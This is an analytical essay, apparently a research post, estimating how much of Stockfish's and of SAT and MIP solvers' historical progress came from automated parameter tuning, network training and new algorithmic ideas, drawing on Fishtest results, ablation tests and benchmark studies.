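Individual commits are easier to label than releases. The next table gives eight changes from different periods, with gains calculated from wins and losses where the commit includes them. The figures for threat inputs, which mark the pieces under attack for the network, come from a developers' message quoted in the thread *Stockfish TI is coming* (2025). The figure for correction history, a record of how far off the evaluation has recently been, comes from the thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025).

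| Date | Change | Type | Gain (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | king and pawn values | automated tune | 2.8 |
| August 2020 | search values, after the first network | tune, method not stated | about 13 (short test) |
| February 2021 | search values | automated tune | 0.8 short, 1.7 long |
| July 2024 | separate evaluation values for the engine's two networks | new rule and automated tune | 0.8 short, 1.1 long |
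| August 2024 | some of the network's weights | automated tune of a trained network | 1.2 short, 1.3 long |
| November 2025 | threat inputs | new network | about 15 on ARM processors, none on x86 |
| November 2025 | search values, after a new network | tune, method not stated | −0.3 short, 2.6 long |
| December 2025 | sharing correction history between threads | new search rule | up to 11 |

The sample is too small and selective to show how common each type is, but it does show why sorting thousands of commits would not establish how much of Stockfish's progress came from tuning. In July 2024, a person had the idea of giving each network its own values, and SPSA found them. Threat inputs added 15 points or nothing depending on the processor, because a network that takes longer to calculate leaves less time for search and has to make up for that loss.

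The estimated gains of accepted patches are also too high on average. According to Fishtest's FAQ, the estimates are unbiased only across all patches, including those that failed, so a later match between the old and new versions tends to show a smaller gain than the sum of the accepted patches' estimates. The FAQ also says that patches are more likely to pass if they happen to suit the openings used for testing. This form of overtuning affects the whole engine, including new rules.

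Three such matches against Stockfish 10 in the summer of 2019 showed leads of 24.1, 22.8 and 23.7 Elo, though developers had kept accepting patches over those three weeks. A gain of 2 Elo could have gone unnoticed, since each result had a margin of error of about 2 Elo. But a user in *Stockfish patches* suspected another cause. Developers often tested two changes separately against the same older version and then accepted both without checking that they worked together. If the second change does nothing once the first is in place, the two gains don't add up, and which change gets the credit depends on the order in which they were added.

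### What an idea is worth when switched off

A different approach is to remove an idea from the finished engine and measure how much strength it loses. In April 2018, Joost VandeVondele did this for 14 parts of Stockfish's search, playing 60,000 short games for each, with an error of about 1.8 Elo (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20180401-0121*). The engine lost 2 Elo without razoring, which gives up early on positions that look hopeless, and 60 Elo without singular extensions, which search a move more deeply if it seems much better than every alternative.

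No accepted SPSA tune of Stockfish's search parameters seems to have gained close to 60 points, so a single good idea can be worth dozens of tunes. But the test may overstate the value of singular extensions. VandeVondele did not retune the rest of the search after removing them, and those settings had been adjusted for years to an engine that had them. Retuning the margins might have recovered some of the 60 points. The figure also includes whatever the developers gained by tuning the extensions' own parameters.

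### From hand tuning to Fishtest

The share of progress from tuning in the narrow sense was probably highest around 2011. Until then the developers had set most values by hand, which left a lot of room for improvement when Kiiski ran his forerunner of the Fishtest tunes. He estimated a gain of 40 to 70 Elo, which is 4 to 7% of Stockfish's total gain since its first version, ignoring differences between rating scales. That was also a large gain for the time. According to Stockfish's blog, version 2.2 gained about 10 Elo on a single core at the start of 2012.

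After Fishtest arrived with Stockfish 3 in 2013, a developer choosing values by hand could propose a penalty of 50 instead of 40 and test it over tens of thousands of games. Releases gained 50 or 60 Elo at a time, and most of the individual changes were too small to notice without Fishtest. *SF Progression since Fishtest inception* credits careful testing for this pace and adds that the rival engines Komodo and Houdini had improved almost as much.

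Trying several values on Fishtest and keeping the best is a slow form of parameter search in which a person picks the candidates. The tuning share counts only automated search, so it excludes gains made this way. Including them would raise the estimate for Stockfish 6 from a sixth to a third.

After 2020 the narrow share was probably smaller than in Kiiski's time. Version 17, for example, gained up to 46 Elo over version 16, according to the Stockfish project. Two of the SPSA tunes described earlier adjusted ordinary settings between those versions. In the usual long games, one lost 0.6 Elo and the other gained 1.1, a net gain of 0.5 Elo, or about 1% of the release's gain. Two tunes of network weights added another 2.5 Elo. There were surely other tunes, but a successful tune of ordinary settings typically gains about 1.3 Elo in the long test, so even ten more would leave the narrow share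 below 30%.

### The network and the broad share

If tuning includes training network weights, its share of Stockfish's progress rose sharply in 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the old evaluation as the work of experts who tested and tuned it on Fishtest. The new evaluation's weights were trained on the scores of millions of positions searched to moderate depth.

*Useful data* reports a tournament of very fast games between Stockfish versions 7 to 15, repeated with three sets of openings.

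| | Openings 1 | Openings 2 | Openings 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from version 7 to 15 (Elo) | 628 | 661 | 555 |
| Gain from version 11 to 12 (Elo) | 174 | 217 | 174 |
| Share of the gain from version 12 alone | 28% | 33% | 31% |
| Share of the gain from versions 12 to 15 | 63% | 63% | 63% |

Version 12 was the first release with the network. If only that release's gain is attributed to training, training accounts for about 30% of the progress between versions 7 and 15. The share rises to 63% if all the gains from version 12 onwards are included. That is too high, because the search and the speed of the code also improved in those years, but 30% may well be too low, since later networks were better than the first. Neither figure includes any gains from ordinary tuning before 2020.

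The measured Elo gain from the neural network depends on the opponents. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026) puts Stockfish 12 only about 130 Elo ahead of Stockfish 11 on engine rating scales, compared with 174 to 217 in matches between Stockfish versions. Matches between versions of the same engine exaggerate small improvements, but this changes each source's share of the total gain only if they exaggerate some kinds of improvement more than others.

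The interaction problem is extreme for the broad share. Suppose the old evaluation rates 0 before retuning and 10 after it, and the trained network rates 180. With random weights, the network would play nonsense and might rate −2,000. If the calculation counts fitting the weights first, fitting is credited with the 10 points from retuning the old evaluation, or 6% of the 180-point gain. If it counts the network first, fitting is credited with 2,180 points, or about 1,200% of the gain. Crediting training with the whole step from version 11 to 12 avoids these unreasonable shares by treating the network and its training as one change, but it gives no credit to the people who designed a network that could run fast enough on an ordinary processor.

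The switch also wiped out earlier gains from tuning. VandeVondele and the other developers removed the old evaluation after version 16. It made up about a quarter of the code, but three tests of 100,000 games each showed that removing it lost only 1.7 to 2.4 Elo (Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*). The removed code included the king and pawn values that candirufish had tuned over two million games. That tuning gained 2.8 Elo in 2018, but it adds almost nothing to the current engine's strength, unless the old evaluation helped to score the positions that trained the first networks.

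### The releases of 2025 and 2026

Recent gains come from several sources. Uski (2025) reported in *Stockfish 14.10.2025 is a big improvement* that the development version was 28 Elo ahead of version 17. He named three changes: a larger table for recording which moves had worked with which pawn structures, the removal of a condition from the capture search, and more efficient use of memory. The table's size is a parameter, but the idea of increasing it may well have come from a developer rather than from automated tuning.

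By December the engine had gained about 10 more points. In *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!*, Stefan Pohl, who runs his own engine tests, attributed them to threat inputs and to a "trick" that speeds up several copies of Stockfish on one machine. According to Stockfish's notes for version 18, the copies now share one set of network weights in memory. This helps testers who run many games at once, but not users who analyze one game at a time.

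At first, threat inputs made no difference on ordinary x86 processors. The developers then improved the code, and before version 18 came out in January 2026 they had "a couple months to tune around" the new networks, according to a participant in *SF18 finally coming* (2026). Version 18's gain of up to 46 Elo over version 17 therefore includes the effects of threat inputs, the faster code that made them practical, and the new settings to go with them.

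Version 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 more Elo. Stockfish's release notes list new inputs that describe pairs of pawns, a new training technique and "further parameter tweaks". These tweaks were to the training process, not the engine's settings, so they count towards the broad share if automated search found them and towards neither share if a person did. Training now uses hundreds of billions of positions, compared with millions in 2020. The main changes in both releases were to the network, which suggests that the broad share is large and the narrow share small, but no published figures separate the two.

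### What twice as many tests would bring

Since the gains can't be sorted by cause, another option is to ask how progress responds to the amount of testing. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, did this for Stockfish between 2013 and 2024, using a formula that economists apply to research:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ.

A is the software's efficiency, and the left-hand side is its growth rate. I is the research input, measured by the number of tests completed on Fishtest per day. The exponent λ determines how much faster progress becomes with more input, β determines how much harder further progress becomes as the software improves, and θ is a constant.

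A comes from converting Elo into computing speed. A lead of E points counts as a speedup by a factor of exp(E/143), so version 18's 46-point lead is equivalent to using a computer 38% faster. The best fit to 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength was λ = 0.392 and β = 0.476.

Doubling the number of tests therefore multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.392 = 1.31. If Stockfish were gaining 40 Elo a year, twice as many tests would raise that to about 52. Within one standard error of λ, the speedup is between 24% and 39%.

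Progress would not stay that fast. Each doubling of efficiency, a gain of 99 Elo, slows progress by 28% unless the number of tests grows, and keeping the same pace takes 2.3 times as many tests. Erdil and colleagues summarize this as the returns to research, λ/β, which is 0.825. If the number of tests keeps growing by 23% a year, its average rate over the period, then by their formula efficiency will eventually grow by about 19% a year. Efficiency grew by an average of 55% a year over the period, including the jump from the first network.

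The statistical evidence that tests affect progress at all is fairly good, with a p-value of about 0.004. But Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that faster progress leads to more tests, rather than the reverse. Volunteers and developers may run more tests when the engine is improving quickly or when somebody has found a promising new direction, as with the neural network in 2020. The usual remedy for this problem, which economists call endogeneity, is to find something that changes the number of tests but affects progress in no other way, such as a power cut at a large donor's data centre. Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable with enough data.

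The conversion from Elo to speed is also questionable. The constant of 143 matches an estimate in *Useful data* that a 1% speedup gains 1.43 Elo in long games, but that estimate is meant for speedups below about 5%. Version 17 beat version 14 by 164 Elo in long games, which the formula converts into a factor of 3.1. In tests by Stockfish's developers, version 14 needed about 16 times as much time to match version 17. If the same discrepancy held throughout Stockfish's history, the returns to research would be about 2.0 instead of 0.825. The 31% would stay the same, because λ doesn't depend on the constant.

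That 31% is weak evidence about tuning in particular. According to Stockfish's guide for developers, Fishtest runs tests of new code, tests of new networks, matches against earlier releases and SPSA tunes side by side. Each counts as one test, so a long tune can count as much as a bad idea that failed after a few thousand games. The number of tests also depends on how many ideas people had. If twice as many developers submitted twice as many patches, the formula would attribute the extra people's contribution to the tests. Doubling the computers while the same few people had the same number of ideas might bring much less than 31%, or the extra capacity might go into longer tunes. Separating the effect of more computing from the effect of more ideas would require the missing breakdown of games and new patches by type.

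### Knowledge from large computers

In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a related problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* He wanted to use chess to estimate how quickly software improves with more research. He offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment that would match an old engine, such as the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world championship, against a current Stockfish.

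The experiment has two parts because newer engines are designed for faster computers. The first part measures how little computing power the new engine needs to beat the old one running on its original hardware. The second measures how much computing power the old engine needs to beat the new one running on modern hardware. In Christiano's example, the new engine might win with 1% of the old computer's power, which would be a 100-fold improvement in software. The old engine might need 10,000 times the modern computer's power, but that figure also includes how much better the new software suits large computers.

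The endgame tables, opening books and what Christiano calls learned heuristics in a modern engine would distort both results, because producing them took enormous numbers of games and calculations on large computers. An old machine may have room to store them, but nobody in 1995 could have afforded the computing needed to produce them. Counting them as better software "could significantly overstate the returns of human R&D", so Christiano wanted to leave them out or at least measure their effect.

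The margins in Stockfish's search are a handful of numbers that any computer could use, but finding them took millions of games. Trained weights fit this description even better. Endgame tables now add almost nothing to Stockfish's strength. According to *Useful data*, they were worth about 15 Elo in fast games in versions 6 to 11 and 2.7 in version 15, and they made no measurable difference in version 17.1. An experiment that removed the tables and kept the network would therefore remove only the least important part of what large computers contributed.

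Using Stockfish 11, the last version without a neural network, as the modern engine excludes the network's contribution. A commenter on Christiano's post recommended it for a different reason, that the network needs more memory than a 1997 computer had. But Stockfish 11 still contains all the parameter values found with SPSA and Fishtest by then. Another commenter estimated that 70% of the progress over 25 years came from software and 30% from hardware. That 70% includes the tuned values, so it doesn't measure the contribution of human ideas alone.

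Christiano was interested in chess because of forecasts of AI research. If AI systems take over the work of human researchers, research effort could grow very quickly, and forecasters want to know how much faster software would then improve. Past progress is a poor guide if it depended partly on computing power that grew over the same period. Suppose a program became twice as efficient while the number of researchers doubled and the computing power for experiments grew tenfold. Attributing the whole gain to the researchers implies that doubling their number doubles efficiency. But if the added computing power contributed half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, twice as many researchers with the same computers would have raised efficiency by only 41%. Erdil and colleagues warn that their own method can also miss the effect of growing computing power for experiments.

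The chess record is still useful for such forecasts. AI companies also spend heavily on experiments, and if their computing power keeps growing along with their research effort, the estimate should include gains from tuning and training. A forecast should exclude those gains only if it assumes many more researchers and no more computers. Some commenters objected more broadly that chess engines improved through an unusually slow accumulation of small tricks, or that the neural networks succeeded because hardware made old methods practical. Christiano replied that machine learning is also an accumulation of small tricks, and that imperfect evidence from several fields is better than none.

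## How much of SAT and integer programming progress came from tuning

The four-version test described for Stockfish would also show how much of solvers' progress came from tuning, but no one appears to have run it on a SAT or MIP solver. Researchers have measured only the total progress. That total can still put an upper limit on tuning's share, provided there is some evidence of how much retuning the defaults improves performance.

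### The measured totals

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) ran three old and three new SAT solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, and counted how many of 200 formulas each solved within 900 seconds.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
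| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved an average of 94 formulas on the old computer, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one, so twenty years of software progress helped at least as much as twenty years of hardware progress. The software's lead is probably larger, because some of the old solvers' answers were wrong. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) note that zChaff and Grasp both report one unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable, and they found further contradictions between the solvers' answers. For their own study, they ran 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly competition winners, on the same machines and six sets of competition formulas. With minor exceptions, newer solvers solved more formulas in every set.

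For MIP, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the fastest solver from around 2001 on each instance with the fastest from around 2020, using the same modern computer. On the 105 instances that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new software was about 50 times faster, a gain of 22% a year. Faster hardware contributed another factor of about 20. The old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 instances in the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set, even with 24 hours for each, while the new ones needed a geometric mean of 104 seconds. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, puts the total speedup since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude, including hardware gains.

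Estimates that start earlier are far higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speedup between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, a speedup of nearly 700,000-fold. But Lodi compared CPLEX versions from 1991 and 2007 directly and found an average speedup of only 68-fold, according to a summary by Koch and colleagues. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the instances within the time limit, while the 2007 version solved 67%. Stopping unfinished runs at the limit makes the old solver look faster than it is.

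The SAT result is a count, but we can guess a speedup from it. Koch and colleagues measured a factor of 20 between an 870 MHz Pentium III and a modern desktop processor. Adjusting that factor for clock speeds gives about 24 between the two computers in the SAT experiment. Since new software on the old machine did about as well as old software on the new machine, the software must also have sped up by a factor in the twenties. The guess is rough because SAT solvers depend on memory and cache as much as on clock speed.

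### Gains that lie outside the totals

These comparisons use the solvers' default settings. The SAT competitions also use only defaults, and *The Configurable SAT Solver Challenge (CSSC)* notes that this rewards robust settings. Koch and colleagues considered tuning the solvers by hand for each instance but decided this was beyond the scope of their study.

These totals therefore exclude the large gains from workload tuning. The 52-fold speedup of CPLEX on the wildlife problems is close to the 50-fold speedup of MIP software over two decades only by coincidence, and it explains none of that improvement.

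Taking the best time for each instance is a small exception, because it is a crude form of tuning for single instances. The newer generation had six runs to choose from, with three MIP solvers each run with one thread and with up to eight, while the older generation had two solvers with one thread. Solvers that are equally fast on average can differ by a factor of 1,000 on individual instances, so the best of six runs will often beat the best of two even if no solver has improved. Part of the 50 comes from this wider choice and from the extra threads.

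### How developers choose defaults

SAT developers have mostly set their defaults by hand, as Spear's did, and checked them on formulas from past competitions. According to Biere and colleagues, entrants test each new technique on earlier benchmark sets, and recent winners have built on the previous year's winner. The 2022 winner ranks ahead of the 2021 winner on all five older sets in their study but just behind it on the 2022 set, which the 2022 winner's developers could not have seen. The difference may be only a formula or two, but we would expect it if part of the yearly gain were overtuning. Overtuning can't explain three decades of progress, though, because the newest solvers also lead on the formulas from 2002 and 2011, and their developers are unlikely to have chosen settings with the 2002 formulas in mind.

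Defaults may also suit the computers on which developers choose them. MapleSat19 was the best of the three new solvers on the 2019 computer but the worst on the 1999 one, where it solved 29 fewer formulas than Glucose. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but one cause they suspected was strong tuning for modern hardware. They advised against repeating the experiment as an open contest, because developers would adapt the modern solvers to the old machine and nobody would do the same for the old solvers.

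MIP developers test on much larger collections. Achterberg and Wunderling compared CPLEX 8.0 from 2002 with CPLEX 12.5 from 2012 on 2,928 models, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per run. The newer version timed out on 87 models, and those runs alone would take one machine ten days. At that rate, testing 1,000 candidate configurations would take more than 27 years of machine time. Capping and shorter limits would reduce this a great deal, but a vendor might still prefer to test one proposed change at a time and leave the configurator to users with narrower workloads.

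The vendors have published little about how they choose their defaults. Koch and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes Xpress, write that solvers have been tuned considerably on the MIPLIB instances, especially those of 2010 and 2017, and that this may exaggerate progress, though they don't estimate by how much. If this tuning made the new solvers 20% faster on MIPLIB and no faster elsewhere, the factor of 50 would fall to about 42 on other problems. They also suggest that today's defaults may be better tuned, in which case the old solvers would gain more from retuning than the new ones. But the new solvers have more parameters and algorithms to choose between, so they may have more to gain.

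Many default settings, such as Gurobi's for cuts, are automatic rules instead of fixed values. A good rule provides some of the benefit of tuning for a workload, so the measured totals include that benefit. Someone still has to choose the rule's thresholds.

### Retuning an existing solver

The most direct test would be to retune the defaults of a solver from 2001 or 2008 and measure how much of its performance gap to a current solver disappears. No published study seems to have done this.

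Spear is the best example for SAT. General tuning with ParamILS improved its geometric mean by 21% and added 11 solved instances in the first round of the 2007 SAT Competition. According to the University of British Columbia, a version configured with ParamILS also won the bit-vector arithmetic category of that year's SMT solver competition. For MIP, the closest equivalent is a single CPLEX configuration in the Hydra-MIP paper, tuned on easy instances from many sources. It was 1.77 times faster than the default, though on a small test set.

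Both gains were improvements over the developers' default settings, so they show how much the developers had missed. They count toward the historical totals only if a later version includes the better settings.

Tuning for a workload can close much larger gaps. The next table, from *Results of the Configurable SAT Solver Challenge 2014* by Hutter, Lindauer and colleagues, gives the number of unsolved test formulas in bounded model checking, a type of hardware verification.

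| Solver | Default | Tuned | Gap to Lingeling, both at defaults | Gap, both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingeling | 20 | 20 | – | – |
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 22 | 22 | 2 | 2 |
| Riss | 39 | 26 | 19 | 6 |
| CryptoMiniSat | 40 | 37 | 20 | 17 |
| Clasp | 44 | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| SparrowToRiss | 62 | 36 | 42 | 16 |

Tuning closed 58 to 68% of the gap for Riss, Clasp and SparrowToRiss, but only 15% for CryptoMiniSat. Riss left fewer of the tuning instances unsolved than Lingeling did (91 against 109), but it didn't keep that lead on the test instances. On IBM's hardware verification formulas, all six solvers left between 69 and 72 unsolved with or without tuning, so there was almost no gap to close. These solvers all competed in the same year, so the table doesn't show how much of the progress between two generations of solvers came from settings.

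The MindOpt Adapter sped up the 2019 version of CPLEX by a factor of 2.7, which is closer to a comparison across time. But it did so by choosing settings for each instance, and no new default could achieve as much.

The missing experiment is now practical for SAT because Biere and colleagues have collected the historic solvers and repaired most of them to compile on modern systems. Someone could tune MiniSat's 2008 version and a recent Kissat with the same budget on one set of formulas, then test the default and tuned versions of both on another set. The experiment would be harder for commercial MIP solvers. Koch and colleagues had to ask vendors for old programs, some of which would not run on one of their newer machines.

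### Bounds on a logarithmic scale

Without that experiment, one can still ask how large the share would be for a given gain from retuning. Speedups multiply, so this calculation needs logarithms. Suppose new algorithms make a solver 25 times faster and better defaults make it twice as fast, for a total factor of 50. A job that took 50 hours now takes one. If the better defaults come first, they cut the job from 50 hours to 25, which is 51% of the 49 hours saved. If they come last, they cut it from two hours to one, or 2% of the savings. On a logarithmic scale their share is the same in either order:

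tuning share = ln(speedup from retuning) / ln(total speedup) = ln 2 / ln 50 = 18%.

| Gain in speed from retuning the defaults | SAT over two decades, roughly 24× | MIP 2001–2020, 50× | MIP 1991–2015, 780,000× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 13% | 10% | 3% |
| 100% | 22% | 18% | 5% |

Taking logarithms removes the effect of order only when the factors are independent, so it doesn't help when some settings work well only with the new code.

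If tuning the defaults of MIP solvers sped them up as much as it did Spear (21%) or CPLEX on easy instances (77%), it would account for 5% or 15% of the 50-fold speedup on a log scale. The share also depends on how the speedup is scored. For the same solvers on MIPLIB 2017, Koch and colleagues obtain a factor of 37 with a one-hour limit and PAR-1, and 8,125 with a 24-hour limit and PAR-100. If tuning doubled the speed, it would account for 19% of the first speedup and 8% of the second, although a heavier penalty for timeouts would usually change the measured gain from tuning too.

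The table assumes that developers retune once. If they retune for every release, the gains can compound, because each new feature may leave the old settings slightly wrong. A gain of 2% a year would account for about 10% of MIP software's progress since 2001. A gain of 10% a year would compound to a factor of 6.7 over twenty years and account for almost half. Tuning's share of progress therefore depends more on how often developers can retune than on how much they gain each time.

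Tuning's share of the speedup in a single release can be almost anything. SCIP 10.0, for example, was only 2% faster than its predecessor. If retuning the defaults had made it 10% faster, the other changes would have made it about 7% slower.

These percentages are also upper limits because they include the effect of values chosen by hand, which the tuning share leaves out.

### From hand-set defaults to generated solvers

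In MIP, the fastest progress came before configurators existed. Bixby and others found CPLEX 8.0 (2002) 12 times faster than CPLEX 5.0 (1997), or about 64% a year. Achterberg and Wunderling measured a speedup of 4.7 times over the next ten years, to version 12.5, or 17% a year. The two studies used different models, so the rates are only roughly comparable. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart by Bixby in which a single version brought an almost tenfold speedup. That version introduced cutting planes on a large scale, together with supporting features. The theory was decades old, and the chart labels the step "Mining Theoretical Backlog". ParamILS came only in 2007, so automated search can have contributed very little to the gains of the 1990s.

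SAT solvers made a first large jump around 2005 and 2006. The gain came from a new component, a preprocessor called SatELite. The 2005 winner ran it before MiniSat and easily beat MiniSat alone in the same competition. The next jump, between 2016 and 2020, is harder to classify. Biere and colleagues attribute it to local search, regular resets of the values that the solver tries first, and more aggressive elimination of variables. Solvers had been eliminating variables since SatELite, so the change was largely in how much effort they spent on it. Kissat, the 2020 winner, has fewer features than its predecessor CaDiCaL but runs its simplification techniques more aggressively. Settings seem to have mattered more by then, though Biere and colleagues don't report whether a configurator or a person chose them.

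The 2021 winner, a version of Kissat, uses a multi-armed bandit to switch between two rules for picking variables. A multi-armed bandit tries several options and increasingly favours those that have worked best, so the solver does some of its own tuning while it runs. The gain counts as part of the solver's default performance, but no configurator ran beforehand, and people came up with the idea of using a bandit.

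Language models then helped to make the overall winner of 2025 and the winner of the SAT track in 2026. Automated search contributed more to these two solvers than to any earlier winner, but it changed the solvers' code, and nobody has measured how much of the gain came from parameters. Choosing better among existing methods could still bring gains. Green and colleagues note that in every competition so far, picking the fastest available solver for each formula would have beaten the winner.

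### Why ideas probably contributed more

Tuning can't switch on an algorithm that a solver doesn't contain. On the MIPLIB instance cap6000, the old solvers explored 16,768 nodes of the search tree and the new ones explored one. On bell5, the number fell from 687,056 to 915. Koch and colleagues found that the old solvers finished 2 of 339 instances without branching, and the new ones 25. They attribute almost every change from unsolvable to solved to better algorithms. More aggressive settings for cuts and preprocessing might have achieved some of these node reductions in the old solvers, but those solvers lacked whole classes of cuts and the routines that detect symmetry.

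Fichte and colleagues also tested several solvers that Donald Knuth wrote in a uniform style, without special implementation tricks, to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's plain backtracking solver solved 4 of the 200 formulas, or 45 with preprocessing. His solver that learns clauses from conflicts solved 98, or 104 with preprocessing. Knuth's settings may have affected these counts, but the difference of 94 formulas without preprocessing is far larger than the gains from general tuning in the cases above.

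The experience with lpsolve is similar, since even a 27-fold speedup from tuning left it far behind CPLEX's defaults on lot sizing problems.

### What the totals may hide

The argument for crediting tuning is that few ideas work without well-chosen parameter values. For example, solvers can simplify a formula during the search, but Biere and colleagues describe deciding when to run each simplification technique, and for how long, as both important and difficult to get right. If a technique slows a solver down at its first settings and speeds it up by 20% after tuning, anyone writing the solver's history will credit the 20% to the technique. Similarly, variable elimination in Spear became useful only after tuning.

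Switching features off one at a time would not separate the two contributions. Koch and colleagues explain that one preprocessing step may allow another to remove more variables, so the features together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. In other cases, when one feature is switched off, the others make up for much of the loss.

The same hardware that made solvers 20 times faster also let developers run about 20 times as many tests on each machine. Statistical methods may not be able to show how much these extra tests contributed. Erdil and colleagues find that in many fields, no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

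This argument is stronger for trial and error in general than for configurators. Most of the hidden search was probably hand tuning. If that work gained 10% a year, it accounts for nearly half of MIP's progress since 2001. But there are few known cases in which a configurator chose settings for general use, and their gains were well below a factor of two. Koch and colleagues observe that each new algorithmic idea helps fewer instances than the last. As the gains from ideas shrink, the same few percent from retuning may make up a larger share of each release's improvement.
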